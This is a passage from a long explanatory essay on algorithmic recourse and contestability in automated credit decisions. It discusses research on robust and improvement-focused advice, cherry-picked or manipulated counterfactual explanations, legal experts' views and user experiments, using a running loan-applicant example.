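| Waits ten months and gets a $3,000 raise | 3 | Approved | Refused (4 points, cut-off 4) |
| Pays off $2,500 and gets a $3,000 raise | 2 | Approved | Approved (3 points, cut-off 4) |

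Paying off her debt is enough for Dana under the current rule, but to be safe in the last column she also has to get a raise. The lender's choice of M therefore determines how much she has to do.

*Optimal Robust Recourse with L<sup>p</sup>-Bounded Model Change* (2025) limits the overall size of the update, as in the middle column, so the weights can't all shift by the maximum at once. *ElliCE* (2026) considers the models that fit the data about as well as the current one, and approximates that set with an ellipsoid so that a formula gives the worst case. This is sensible if the lender retrains on similar data, because the new model will probably be in that set. It offers less protection if the lender becomes more cautious and moves the cut-off.

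Upadhyay and colleagues compared robust advice with two standard methods. These are the results for logistic regression, with cost measured as the total change in the features:

| Data | Nearest counterfactual: still valid (cost) | Cheapest allowed change: still valid (cost) | Robust advice: still valid (cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, after corrections | 54% (1.02) | 53% (0.85) | 94% (3.13) |
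| Small-business loans, later years | 31% (3.57) | 16% (1.50) | 98% (3.14) |
| Students, another school | 29% (8.37) | 43% (5.29) | 67% (10.88) |

The small-business data is the most relevant to Dana, since it covers 2,102 California loans made between 1989 and 2012. In that data, robust advice almost always still led to approval after the update, but it took about twice the effort of the easiest allowed change. On German Credit, it took more than three times the effort of either alternative. Upadhyay and colleagues say that their method doesn't substantially increase the effort required, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) also describes greater effort as a drawback of preparing for the worst case.

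The two studies disagree about how often ordinary advice fails. Both compared the original German Credit data with the corrected version, using logistic regression and the same method of generating advice. Rawal and colleagues found that 4% of the advice stopped working, while Upadhyay and colleagues found 46%. The second figure also varied a lot between training runs, so the failure rate seems to depend heavily on how the researchers prepared the data and trained the models. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of the risk that a real applicant faces.

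### When the world changes but the model doesn't

Advice often takes months or years to carry out. Suppose everyday costs add $100 a month to Dana's card balances. If she takes six months, she has to pay off $3,100 to get down to 70%, not $2,500. A margin of $300 would cover only a three-month delay.

In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) prove that whatever fixed margin the advice includes, some combination of trend and delay will make the advice fail. They propose forecasting the range of situations the applicant could be in when the action takes effect, and looking for advice that works across that range.

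They tested this by adding an artificial trend in income to a loan dataset and keeping the model fixed. The table compares their method with six versions of robust advice that ignore time.

| Time step | Advice that ignores time: still valid | Advice based on a forecast: still valid |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78–92% | 82% |
| 60 | 39–65% | 89% |
| 70 | 42–66% | 84% |
| 100 | 7–39% | 72% |

The applicants could change their income and savings, but only income followed a trend. The forecasting method included income in its recommended changes, while the others left it out. Its success rate at step 100 averaged 72%, but the standard deviation across ten runs was 41 percentage points, so it must have failed badly in some of them. It also depends on a good forecast. On data about criminal reoffending, it underestimated the trend, and by step 100 the best method that ignored time did better (87% against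 78%).

De Toni and colleagues invented the trends in their experiment, so it shows that advice can stop working over time but not how often this happens. Banks' records of people who reapplied after a refusal could show how often, but banks rarely share them.

Dana could ask for new advice after a second refusal, but she would need time to follow that too, and her situation could change again in the meantime.

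### When many people follow the same advice

Suppose the lender approves any group in which at least 80% of people repay. Of 100 past applicants with a short history, a low income and card use of 70% or less, 90 repaid. The lender then advises 100 people like Dana to lower their card use. If they changed nothing, 60 of them would repay.

If all 100 newcomers open another card and leave it unused, their card use falls but their debts stay the same, and still only 60 of them repay. The group now has 200 people, of whom 150 (75%) repay. A model retrained on these records will refuse the whole group, including people who never had full cards. If the newcomers pay off debt instead, and this raises the number of them who repay to 80, the group's repayment rate is 85% and the lender keeps approving its members.

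König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, call advice performatively valid if it still leads to approval after people follow it and the lender retrains its model. A fraction α of the retraining data is old records, and the rest comes from people who followed the advice. For every α from 0 to 1, the best model for this mixture must still approve the changed applications that the original model would have approved.

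The main example is an employer that screens software engineers. A master's degree teaches applicants something about the job, so it is a cause of skill. Activity on the code-sharing site GitHub is an effect of skill, and applicants can fake this activity with free tools that post changes every day. If many applicants use such tools, a retrained model will stop relying on GitHub activity, and the people who followed the advice to increase it will have gained nothing.

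The experiments covered five artificial settings and a model of first-year college grades fitted to real data. In each, applicants could change one cause and one effect of the outcome, and the researchers made the effect easier to change. On the college data, the acceptance rate after retraining fell by nearly 80% for people who had followed ordinary counterfactuals or causal recourse, but did not fall for people whose advice targeted the cause. The size of the drop partly reflects the setup, because the easier change was always the one that did not affect the outcome.

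Even advice to change a cause of qualification can fail. In another of König and colleagues' examples, 55% of applicants with a degree are qualified, and the employer accepts a group if at least half its members are qualified. The rejected applicants have no degree and are less able to work independently, though the employer can't observe that ability directly. If they all get degrees, their chances of being qualified improve, but only about 18% of them become qualified. Once they make up a fifth of the training data, a degree is a weaker sign of qualification, and the updated model rejects every applicant who has one.

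The surest protection is to exclude effects of the outcome from both the model and the advice. A lender would then have to give up very useful predictors, such as a record of missed payments, which is arguably more a sign of financial trouble than a cause of it.

Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, study a lender that repeatedly retrains its model as applicants respond to it. They look for a stable model, one that the lender would get again if it retrained on data from people who had responded to it. On data from 30,000 Taiwanese credit card clients, repeated retraining reached a stable model within a few rounds. On semi-synthetic loan data, it did so only when people responded weakly to the advice. When they responded strongly, the model never settled, so the requirements for approval would have kept changing. Updating the model in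 small steps worked better. All the responses were simulated, and the mathematical guarantee covers only responses far weaker than those in the experiments.

### A better score or a better chance of repaying

König and his co-authors had already proposed a remedy, which is to recommend only changes that improve the outcome itself. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021), in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, required advice to improve both the prediction and the true outcome. A year later, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, dropped the condition about the prediction. For a loan, their version is:

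Minimize cost(a; x) such that Pr( the applicant would repay after action a, given x ) ≥ γ.

They dropped the other condition because it could withhold a cheap and real improvement just because the current model fails to recognize it. Approval should follow anyway if the model is accurate. If the lender approves people whose predicted chance of repaying is above t, and the predictions are right on average for the people who take the action, the chance of approval is at least

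(γ − t) / (1 − t).

With γ = 95% and t = 50%, the advice guarantees a 90% chance of approval. But few borrowers default, so a lender may well set t much higher. With t = 90%, the same advice guarantees only a 50% chance, and γ would have to rise to 99% to bring it back to 90%.

The three kinds of advice gave very different results on semi-synthetic data about programmers. The second and third rows use a target probability of 95%.

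| Advice | Became qualified | Accepted | Accepted by a model refitted on the same data | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.34 |
| Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.11 |
| Improvement only | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |

Improvement was rated as taking about a hundred times as much effort as causal recourse. The ratio depends on weights that the researchers made up, with one more level of education counting as much as 50,000 GitHub contributions, but few people would doubt that a degree takes more effort.

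In König and colleagues' tables, refitted models accepted between 60% and 100% of the people who had followed advice that doesn't aim at improvement, across the four datasets. These results are less discouraging than their statement that other models are unlikely to accept people who follow such advice. Approval is at greater risk when a model is retrained on records of people who have gamed it, as in the 2025 experiments.

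Like causal recourse, the method needs causal knowledge that lenders seldom have. Paying off $2,500 probably makes Dana more likely to repay a new loan, because she will owe less each month. Waiting ten months is harder to classify. A long credit history may only be a sign of reliability, in which case waiting wouldn't make her more reliable. The improvement rule would then exclude waiting, even though it is honest and would help her get approved.

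### Whose interest does gaming harm?

A lender has good reason to worry about advice like "lower your card use", because Dana could follow it by opening an unused card without becoming a better risk. Barocas and colleagues treat such gaming as a special case of the gap between features and actions. Gaming may also be bad for Dana, since she could get a loan she can't repay, and a default would hurt her record for years.

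But some people whom a model rejects would have repaid the loan. They don't need to become a better risk, so an easy way to raise their score corrects the lender's mistake. Advice limited to ways of becoming a better risk would have them make difficult, unnecessary changes. König and colleagues also accept that gaming a model may be justified when the model does something morally questionable.

Neither the lender nor Dana knows in advance whether she is one of these people, so improvement is the better default for advice that takes a lot of time or money. Such advice is also more likely to still work after the model is retrained. The lender can reduce gaming without hiding its reasons by describing the action as well as the feature: "Pay off $2,500 of your card debt, which would bring your card use down to 70%."

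### Should the lender have to keep its word?

Robust advice makes Dana do extra work in case the lender changes its rule. The lender could carry that risk instead by promising to approve her if she completes the advice by a certain date. Rawal and colleagues call it critical that a decision-maker can honor its advice, because broken promises harm applicants and the lender's credibility. König and colleagues argue that advice must either stay valid indefinitely or have a clear expiry date. They cite Wachter and colleagues, Barocas and colleagues, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano in support.

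König and colleagues also state the main objection, which is that a guarantee is "a binding commitment to misclassification" if the advice doesn't improve the applicant's chance of repaying. Putting a deadline on the guarantee limits the damage. Suppose the lender lowers its cut-off to 4, and 40 people then return with 4 points before their deadlines. If the lender expects to lose an average of $150 on each, honoring the guarantees would cost $6,000. The lender can estimate and plan for that cost much more easily than Dana can predict the next version of the model.

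The lender may also want to keep its promise without being forced to. In the economic model of *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* (2023), accepting someone who has followed the advice is always at least as profitable as rejecting them. The lender's promise to reject people who didn't follow it does need enforcing, because some of them would be profitable customers. However, this result applies to a lender whose view of its applicants hasn't changed, and Dana needs protection when the lender has become more pessimistic since it wrote to her.

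A useful deadline allows enough time for the action. Six months might be enough to pay off $2,500 but not to lengthen a credit history by ten months. The lender should also state what must stay the same, for example that Dana has no new defaults, since it can't reasonably promise approval regardless of what else happens to Dana in the meantime.

A legal duty to honor advice could discourage lenders from giving any. The US, EU and Colorado laws described earlier don't require a lender to name a change that the applicant can make, so a lender worried about the cost of honoring its advice could send only the reasons for the rejection. The duty would work better if it applied only to lenders that choose to give specific targets, and if they could set the expiry date but had to print it in the letter.

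## Can the explanation show that the decision was wrong?

Suppose the lender's record shows Dana's card limits totaling $10,000, but a bank has since raised one of them and they now total $14,000. Her $9,500 of debt is then 68% of her limits rather than 95%, so she should have received 4 points and been approved. She needs to find the mistake and get the lender to reverse its decision, and advice on paying off debt won't help her do that.

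Huang and Grote define contestability as giving a person information they can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. They distinguish contesting a past decision from both recourse and justification, which concerns whether anyone should use the model at all. Experts can justify a model by testing it on many cases, and the burden of proof is on the organization that uses it. But when Dana contests a refusal, she has to find the error herself, and the lender may not want her to find it.

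Huang and Grote accept evidence that shows a possibility of error serious enough to start a review. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, look for stronger evidence that should make the lender reverse the decision. They also separate two meanings of "wrong". A refusal is normatively incorrect if the applicant would in fact have repaid. It is epistemically incorrect if her true features give her a chance of repaying above the lender's own cut-off. A lender that requires a 90% chance and refuses someone with an 80% chance is following its own standard, although she would probably have repaid.

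### Which errors does a counterfactual reveal?

Huang and Grote discuss three kinds of error, starting with discrimination. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, applied for low-skill service jobs, and the employers' algorithm used the results of a personality test. To contest the rejections, he needed to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. He would still have had to show that his illness explained the result and, using reports from earlier jobs, that it didn't affect his work. A counterfactual that directly changes a forbidden feature can be enough by itself, for example if it shows that the employer would have interviewed a white applicant with the same record.

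The difficulty is getting the right counterfactual. It might also be true that Behm would have got the job with a PhD, but that wouldn't have helped his case. Counterfactuals useful for contesting a decision tend to change features such as race or age, which are useless for recourse, so one counterfactual will rarely serve both purposes. Forbidden features can also matter only in combination. A rejected Black woman might still have been rejected if she were a white woman or a Black man, but accepted if she were a white man. To rule out discrimination on three yes-or-no features, someone would have to check seven combinations, and for ten features, 1,023.

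In the second kind of error, a generally sound pattern doesn't fit the person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital whose model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual is that he would have had a lower risk if he weren't vegan. This makes sense for most people because vegan diets tend to contain less iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, and people with it tend to have too much iron. The counterfactual shows him the pattern, but he needs some medical knowledge to recognize that it doesn't apply to him.

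The third kind covers mistakes in data or calculation. A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debt-to-income ratio is too high, but a clerical error, outdated data or an incorrect formula has made the figure wrong. She will discover this if the counterfactual gives a ratio that would have been low enough and she knows that hers is already lower, but not if it mentions her savings instead. Huang and Grote conclude that showing applicants their records and asking them to check would be easier and more reliable. For applicants to catch a wrong formula, the bank would have to show them the ratio it calculated as well as the debts and income they reported.

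### What does a sufficient reason add?

A sufficient reason is better than a counterfactual for finding errors in the data, provided that its guarantee covers all possible applicants. Dana only has to check whether the stated condition is true of her. If it is, the lender would still have refused her after correcting any errors in the rest of her record. So if correcting her record would have led to an approval, at least one fact in the condition must be false.

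Both of Dana's sufficient reasons include nearly full cards (B), so she would find the mistake about her limits whichever one the lender sent. She might not find it from a counterfactual, because the lender could truthfully say, without mentioning her cards, that it would have approved the recorded application with a longer credit history and a higher income. A local guarantee might not reveal the mistake either. If it covers only applicants whose card use is within 10 percentage points of the recorded 95%, it doesn't apply to Dana's true figure of 68%.

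However, a false fact in the stated reason doesn't prove that the decision should change. Suppose the lender tells Omar it refused him for nearly full cards and a short history (B and C), and he proves that his cards aren't nearly full. He drops from 10 points to 7 but is still over the line because of his recent default (A), which the letter never mentioned. As the duality between reasons and changes implies, corrections can reverse the refusal only if they remove the default and one of the other two penalties. If the default is also an error and belongs to someone else with the same name, Omar has to win two disputes, and he learns about the second only after winning the first. The lender could prevent this delay by listing both sufficient reasons at the start.

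| What went wrong | Would one counterfactual reveal it? | Would one sufficient reason reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| False facts in the record | Only if it mentions one of them | Yes, at least one of them, if correcting the record would reverse the decision |
| Direct use of forbidden features | Only if it changes one of them | Yes, at least one of them, if changing only those features would reverse the decision |
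| A pattern that doesn't fit the person | Only if it mentions the pattern and the person knows why it doesn't fit | Only under the same conditions |
| Too many points for a feature | No | No |

The last column again depends on a guarantee that covers all possible applicants. If the model uses a stand-in for a forbidden feature, as Behm's personality test may have been, neither explanation helps much unless the applicant can show the connection.

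### What if the lender picks the explanation?

In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) describe a lender, Bob, who tells a rejected applicant, Alice, that he would have accepted her if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. She gets a raise, reapplies two years later and succeeds. She never learns that Bob would also have accepted her the first time if she had been a man. Bob had said he preferred explanations with the fewest changes, so by his own standard he should have given her that one. Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if it isn't the best available one by the standard the provider is supposed to be using.

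A lender can avoid getting caught by deciding afterward what counts as the closest counterfactual. In another of their examples, a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job earns €25,000. The counterfactual with the fewest changes makes her a man who earns €28,000. The lender would rather tell her that she needed to earn €26,000, have a permanent job and be a year older. That changes three features instead of two, but on one common measure of distance it is slightly closer to her application (1.025 against 1.044). The lender can therefore claim that it always gives the closest counterfactual.

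Hinns and colleagues used a standard set of census records to test whether an auditor would notice a provider cherry-picking explanations. The provider claimed to minimize the number of changes but secretly avoided changing sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor had the code for the stated procedure but found nothing suspicious in the first ten cases. Among the first 100 cases, eight showed that a better explanation had been available. Detection was harder when the researchers varied the random numbers used to train the model and to search for explanations. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the search that avoided those three features changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted search, so an auditor couldn't identify cherry-picking from the number of changes. Hinns and colleagues recommend fixing a standard, reproducible procedure in advance instead of relying on detection.

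A model's owner can also build the model to mislead auditors. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) trains models that seem to require equally large changes from two groups when an auditor uses the usual search methods. Slightly altering the favored group's applications makes the same methods find much smaller changes. The owner can therefore give that group an easy route to approval and still pass the audit. Hinns and colleagues cite similar results for SHAP and for LIME, another popular method. Both methods test a model on artificially altered cases, so a model can discriminate against real applicants but not in the artificial cases.

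Exact sufficient reasons leave less room for this. Darwiche and Hirth's result on biased decisions implies that every sufficient reason that holds for all possible applicants would have to mention Alice's sex. Bob could still lie, and Alice can't see the model to check that everyone who meets the stated condition is rejected. But an auditor could disprove that claim by finding one approved applicant who meets the condition. Asking a chatbot to check the letter probably wouldn't help Alice. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) found that language models do little better than chance when they judge whether explanations of denied requests are correct.

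### What should make the lender reverse its decision?

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that even honest explanations of the usual kinds can show only that the model makes a mistake about the applicant or someone similar. Suppose the lender refuses someone with card use of 71%, and the counterfactual explanation says that an otherwise identical applicant at 70% would be approved. If people this similar should get the same decision, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it could be the approval.

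LIME gives even weaker evidence. It fits a simple linear formula to the model's behavior around the applicant, and the formula might imply that asking for a larger loan makes approval more likely. If that is backward, some of the predicted probabilities nearby must be wrong, but the errors may be too small to change any decision. Freiesleben and colleagues reach a similarly negative conclusion about Anchors, the method described earlier for finding short rules with few exceptions. All of this assumes that the applicant's intuition is right, and it may not be. For example, a lender has good reason to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently.

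*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) makes the more basic objection that anyone who disputes the output of LIME or SHAP is disputing an approximation of the model and not the model itself. The objection has less force against a counterfactual or a verified sufficient reason, because each is a true statement about what the model does.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender by its own standards. The simplest is proof that the data were incorrect. If Dana can prove that her limits total $14,000, and the model approves the corrected application, the lender can refuse her only by doubting its own model.

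The second is relevant information that was not among the model's inputs, which they call overruling evidence. For example, a student flagged for cheating by a program might produce drafts and a version history of the essay. Yaojun's diagnosis is another example. The argument for considering such evidence is that decisions should rest on all the available evidence, and Freiesleben and colleagues state a theorem that more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions. They state it for any cut-off, but it holds at 50% and can fail at others. Suppose a lender requires a 90% chance of repaying and approves 200 people who each seem to have a 94.5% chance. On average, 11 of these approvals are wrong. New evidence then shows that 100 of the people are certain to repay and the other 100 have an 89% chance. The lender now refuses the second hundred, and on average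 89 of those refusals are wrong. The example is an argument against collecting more data about everyone, but not against appeals, since applicants would normally submit only evidence that helps them.

The third is disagreement between equally good models. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process. Suppose the lender trains 100 models in the same way, and 60 refuse Dana while 40 approve her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 40 of the models are wrong, so a model picked at random had at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her. This isn't the chance that her refusal was wrong, because if refusal is the correct decision, the lender got it right however many other models would have approved her. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to review a decision, but a weaker reason to reverse it than a proven error in the data.

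### Letting applicants query the model

Huang and Grote propose letting applicants query the model a limited number of times. Behm could have checked whether the result changed with a better personality score, and then with a different race. The employer couldn't have chosen only the answers that suited it, and Behm wouldn't have had to disclose his medical history to get a relevant explanation. Freiesleben and colleagues also recommend this kind of access, along with telling people what data the lender used. Dana would need only one query, in which she entered her correct card use.

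Other people may not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with an unexplained headache who knows everything about his own life except which part matters to the doctor. They suggest that case workers with legal, statistical and practical knowledge could help people choose their questions. Applicants may also read too much into an answer. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) warns that intuitive readings of a counterfactual can be false for a complex model. For example, an approval at 70% credit card use wouldn't prove that such a model also approves at 60%. The paper proposes adding a card with an interpretation that is valid for the model in question.

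The proposal faces three practical objections:

- **Cost.** Answering a query costs the lender almost nothing, but case workers are expensive. Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is tolerable. A lender could limit the expense by showing everyone their record first and offering a case worker only to those who still want to contest.
- **Gaming.** People who learn how a model works can adjust their applications to suit it, and Huang and Grote worry that privileged people will be best placed to do so. But queries for contesting mostly concern features that people can't easily change, or corrections that they would have to document. A lender could allow those and restrict open-ended experiments with card use.
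- **Trade secrecy.** With enough answers, someone could reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. A limit per person helps only if people don't pool their results. The invented lender has 16 possible applications, so two people with eight queries each could work out its entire decision rule. For a realistic model, 1,000 applicants with ten queries each would produce 10,000 answers. Restricting which features people can vary would help here as well.

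That restriction makes it harder for an applicant to check whether a factor such as postal code is standing in for race, because the applicant would need to vary that factor. If a lender in the EU invokes secrecy, an authority or court decides how much the applicant may see.

### How legal experts judged four methods

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts to assess explanations of refused loans under the GDPR. They contacted about 30 specialists, received nine usable questionnaires, and then held six interviews of about half an hour each. The experts took the role of internal legal consultant at a bank that used a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The model was 81.5% accurate on German credit data.

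Everyone saw a global SHAP chart, which ranks the features that matter most to the model overall. Each expert also saw two of three methods that explain an individual decision. Local SHAP shows how much each feature contributed, DiCE gives altered applications that the model would approve, and LORE gives one rule for the refusal and another for an approval. The experts rated each method against several criteria, including these four:

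| Method (experts who rated it) | Clear to an average consumer? | Gives enough of the reasons? | Lets the person contest? | Lets the person check lawfulness and fairness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP (9) | No | No | No | No |
| Local SHAP (8) | Split | No, by a small majority | Split | No |
| DiCE (6) | Mostly no | Split | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| LORE (4) | Split | No | No or unsure | Split |

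The counterfactual method did best for contesting a decision. One expert said it would let customers check that the bank had entered their data correctly, but another couldn't see how it would help anyone assess the risk of discrimination. Of the four methods, LORE comes closest to pairing a sufficient reason with a counterfactual, but four people are too few to support a conclusion about it. The experts also wanted plain text alongside the charts, and in the interviews some asked for a justification of the decision as well as an account of how the model reached it.

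Each expert saw one customer whom the model had correctly rated as high risk and one whom it had rated wrongly. Their answers hardly differed between the two. The questions were about the quality of the explanations, so the study doesn't show whether any of the methods would have helped someone tell which refusal was the mistake. State and colleagues advise caution because there were few participants.

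The low marks for global SHAP cast doubt on some earlier court decisions. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) reports that the Amsterdam court of appeal held in 2023 that a company had to disclose only the aggregate weights of its factors. Since the EU court's 2025 ruling, such general information is unlikely to be enough, because a company must now explain how it used the person's own data.

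### Should people have a right to an explanation?

Górski argues that technical explanations of credit scores can become a "regulatory fiction", in which a lender complies formally but tells the customer nothing useful. He bases much of this on the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since November 20, 2026, according to SmarterArticles. Under the directive, consumers can ask for a clear explanation, human intervention and a review of the decision if a lender's credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if that processing isn't the sole basis for the decision.

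Górski wants lenders to justify each decision with the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument that connects them. (Huang and Grote instead use "justification" to mean the case for using a model at all.) He points out that nobody expects a judge to describe which neurons fired, but a judge who relies on an expert must still do more than report that the expert decided.

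However, the lender could write a persuasive argument that had nothing to do with the refusal. According to a review in Jotwell, the legal scholars Babic and Cohen call simplified explanations of AI decisions "insincere" because they offer plausible reasons without any guarantee that these were the actual ones. The review adds that no such guarantee is possible when a simple explanation describes a complex system. That goes too far, since a verified sufficient reason can be short and exactly true of a complex model, though it may be one of several, as Omar's case shows. Górski's proposal would be safer if a lender had to reconsider the decision whenever the justification it gave turned out to be false.

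Some philosophers doubt that people should have a right to an explanation. Kate Vredenburgh defended the right in 2022 by appealing to informed self-advocacy, meaning that people need to understand how institutions treat them to pursue their goals and defend their interests. Huang and Grote summarize the main criticisms. Taylor objects, as do Karlan and Kugelberg, that the right would require more transparency from algorithms than anyone demands of traditional institutions. Grote and Paulo had argued earlier that most people lack the statistical and specialist knowledge to use such explanations. They preferred that independent bodies establish a model's safety, as regulators do for medicines.

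Vredenburgh answers the problem of expertise by proposing that people get expert help. Huang and Grote took their idea of case workers from this proposal. They also reply that the critics' alternatives give the individual no role. Freiesleben and colleagues add that a right to contest a decision is meaningless without the evidence needed to use it, and that if a company can't provide that evidence, perhaps it shouldn't automate the decision.

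The critics are persuasive about the model as a whole, which Dana cannot test. But an independent body could certify that the lender's model is highly accurate without discovering that her card limits were out of date. She could spot that error in a minute, without statistical training, if the lender showed her the figure, and showing it would not require unusual openness.

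## Which explanations help people in experiments?

Experiments can show whether people would really spot such an error, and what else they do with an explanation, but researchers seldom run them. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, cite a survey of more than 100 methods for generating counterfactuals, only 21% of which had gone through any test with users. The experiments that do exist measure four different outcomes:

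- whether people like an explanation, trust it or feel that they understand it
- whether they can predict the model's decision in another case
- whether they choose a good action, such as a change that leads to approval or a challenge to a wrong decision
- whether they later get a better result, such as a loan or a higher credit score

Most of the evidence concerns the first three. In several experiments, the explanations people liked best, or felt most confident with, led them to worse choices.

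### One target or a ranked list?

Upadhyay and colleagues ran three experiments with about 100 people each. Participants played career counselors for students whom an employer had rejected for an internship. For each student, they saw a résumé with zero to five stars in four skills, an explanation of the rejection and a timetable of courses for the next three semesters. They could pick up to four courses, each of which added one star. Their plan had to get the student accepted as soon as possible, because the students were struggling to pay rent.

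A simple formula that ignored the timetable decided who got in. In some tasks, the courses the explanation pointed to fitted into two semesters. In others they took three, although a different plan would have worked in two. Dana would have the same problem if a letter told her to wait ten months and get a raise when she could pay off her cards sooner.

The researchers compared a plain list with three alternatives. The list, which they call reason codes, ranked the three most important skills and gave no targets. The alternatives were a counterfactual (the most similar résumé that the formula would accept), a bar chart of how much each skill counted, and a pair of counterfactuals. Results for the plain list from the same experiment are in parentheses.

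| Alternative to the list | Plans that succeeded | Semesters needed, timetable fits | Semesters needed, timetable conflicts | People who preferred it to the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% (77.2%) | 2.00 (2.08) | 2.90 (2.47) | 74% |
| Bar chart | 81.0% (79.2%) | 2.09 (2.06) | 2.62 (2.52) | 76% |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% (72.3%) | 2.00 (2.01) | 2.95 (2.36) | 75% |

About three-quarters of participants in each experiment preferred the counterfactual, but the list led to faster plans on average whenever there was a timetable conflict. These averages cover only successful plans. In the first experiment, when there was a timetable conflict, about 41% of all plans based on the list, including those that failed, got the student accepted within two semesters, compared with about 8% of those based on the counterfactual.

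The participants' comments suggest why. Most people who saw a counterfactual simply copied its courses. People who saw the list thought more about time, and many moved on to the next skill if courses in the top one started too late. One participant wrote that the list "feels more like advice".

A second counterfactual helped a lot with getting accepted, but it helped with getting accepted faster only if it suited the student. When only one of the two counterfactuals fitted into two semesters, people chose well and needed 2.13 semesters, compared with 2.34 with the list. When neither fitted, most people followed one of them anyway.

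Whether the faster plan was better depends on what a person loses if it fails. A successful two-semester plan earned a bonus of five cents, a successful three-semester plan earned one cent, and a failed plan earned nothing. Copying the counterfactual was certain to work, so trying the faster plan instead earned more on average only if it had more than a 20% chance of success. A real applicant who would lose a year by failing could sensibly take the slower, certain route. For that applicant, an explanation with two counterfactuals looks like the best of the four.

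The list in this experiment was also better than many refusal letters. It ranked the skills by their weight in the formula, so a course in the top skill always raised the score most. Students could also improve every skill on the list. One of the two methods in the commentary on US credit law would leave Dana's card balances off her list. The experiment supports telling people what counts most and letting them plan how to improve, but it doesn't show that the reasons lenders now send would work as well.

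### What people say they prefer

Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, asked 698 people to rank six styles of explanation. Each participant read one of six stories, so only about 116 of them judged the refused loan. In that story, a bank's AI system turns down Jane, a 67-year-old retiree who wants to renovate her home. The participants ranked these explanations of the decision:

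- a complete account of all the factors
- a counterfactual
- a contrast with a customer who got a loan
- a contrast with Jane's own successful application two years earlier
- a short comparison with a similar customer who was also unsuccessful
- a longer version of that comparison

Across all six stories, people rated the complete account highest for detail, clarity, usefulness and trust, although they found it harder to pick out the important information. For the loan, however, the counterfactual and the contrast with a successful customer were the most popular.

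That could be because of the explanations' content rather than their style. According to the counterfactual, Jane could have had the loan if she had been employed with an income above $40,000. Many participants said that employment or income was what mattered for a loan, so this matched what they already believed. The complete account also included that she was single and female, which a US lender is not allowed to hold against her, and a few participants objected to such details. Ahn and colleagues report that people favored explanations that fitted their prior beliefs.

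The participants ranked the explanations but didn't have to use them. Jane, a 67-year-old retiree, may find it nearly impossible to get a job that pays $40,000, so the counterfactual's popularity is not evidence that she could act on it. Participants also disagreed about comparisons with other people. Of the 77 who commented on them, 14 disliked any such comparison, while 17 liked comparisons with someone typical or similar.

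Shorter explanations aren't always more popular either. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) tested "even if" explanations like the one suggested earlier for Dana. Participants read 32 loan scenarios and chose which of two versions was more useful. The shorter version described only a change that would not have altered the decision, and the longer one also named a second, hidden feature that helped explain the result. For refused loans, participants chose the longer version 80% of the time.

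The style of an explanation may not much affect whether people think a decision is fair. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) reports that Binns and colleagues found style mattered less than the situation.

### Predicting the next decision

*Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people could use an explanation to predict how a model would treat other applications. The 252 participants imagined applying for loans from a lender whose model used four features: the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, the loan amount and the loan term. Half saw ordinary counterfactuals with a single value for each feature, such as an income of $854. The rest saw ranges, such as an income between $412 and $1,013, and the model would approve any application that fell inside all the ranges.

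Meeting a set of ranges like this is sufficient for approval, whereas an ordinary counterfactual describes a single approved application. The experiment therefore comes close to comparing a guaranteed rule with a counterfactual, except that the rule guarantees approval rather than rejection.

Each participant answered 12 questions of three kinds: which change would most likely lead to approval, whether the model would approve a new application, and which feature of an approved application, if changed slightly, would most likely lead to rejection.

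| Measure | Ranges | Single values |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (out of 12) | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| Felt understanding (out of 25) | 18.33 | 13.49 |
| Predictions made with high confidence (out of 4) | 2.17 | 1.31 |

The gap in correct answers is very large, but much of it probably comes from how much information each group had. Someone who knows only that the model approves an income of $854 can't tell how far it could fall before the decision changed. Of the 125 people who saw single values, 45 described judging applications by how close they were to the example, which is unreliable because a nearby application can be on the wrong side of a threshold. People who saw ranges often just checked whether each number fell inside. The experiment shows that ordinary people can use a guarantee when they have one, but not that they find ranges easier to understand than single values with the same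 information.

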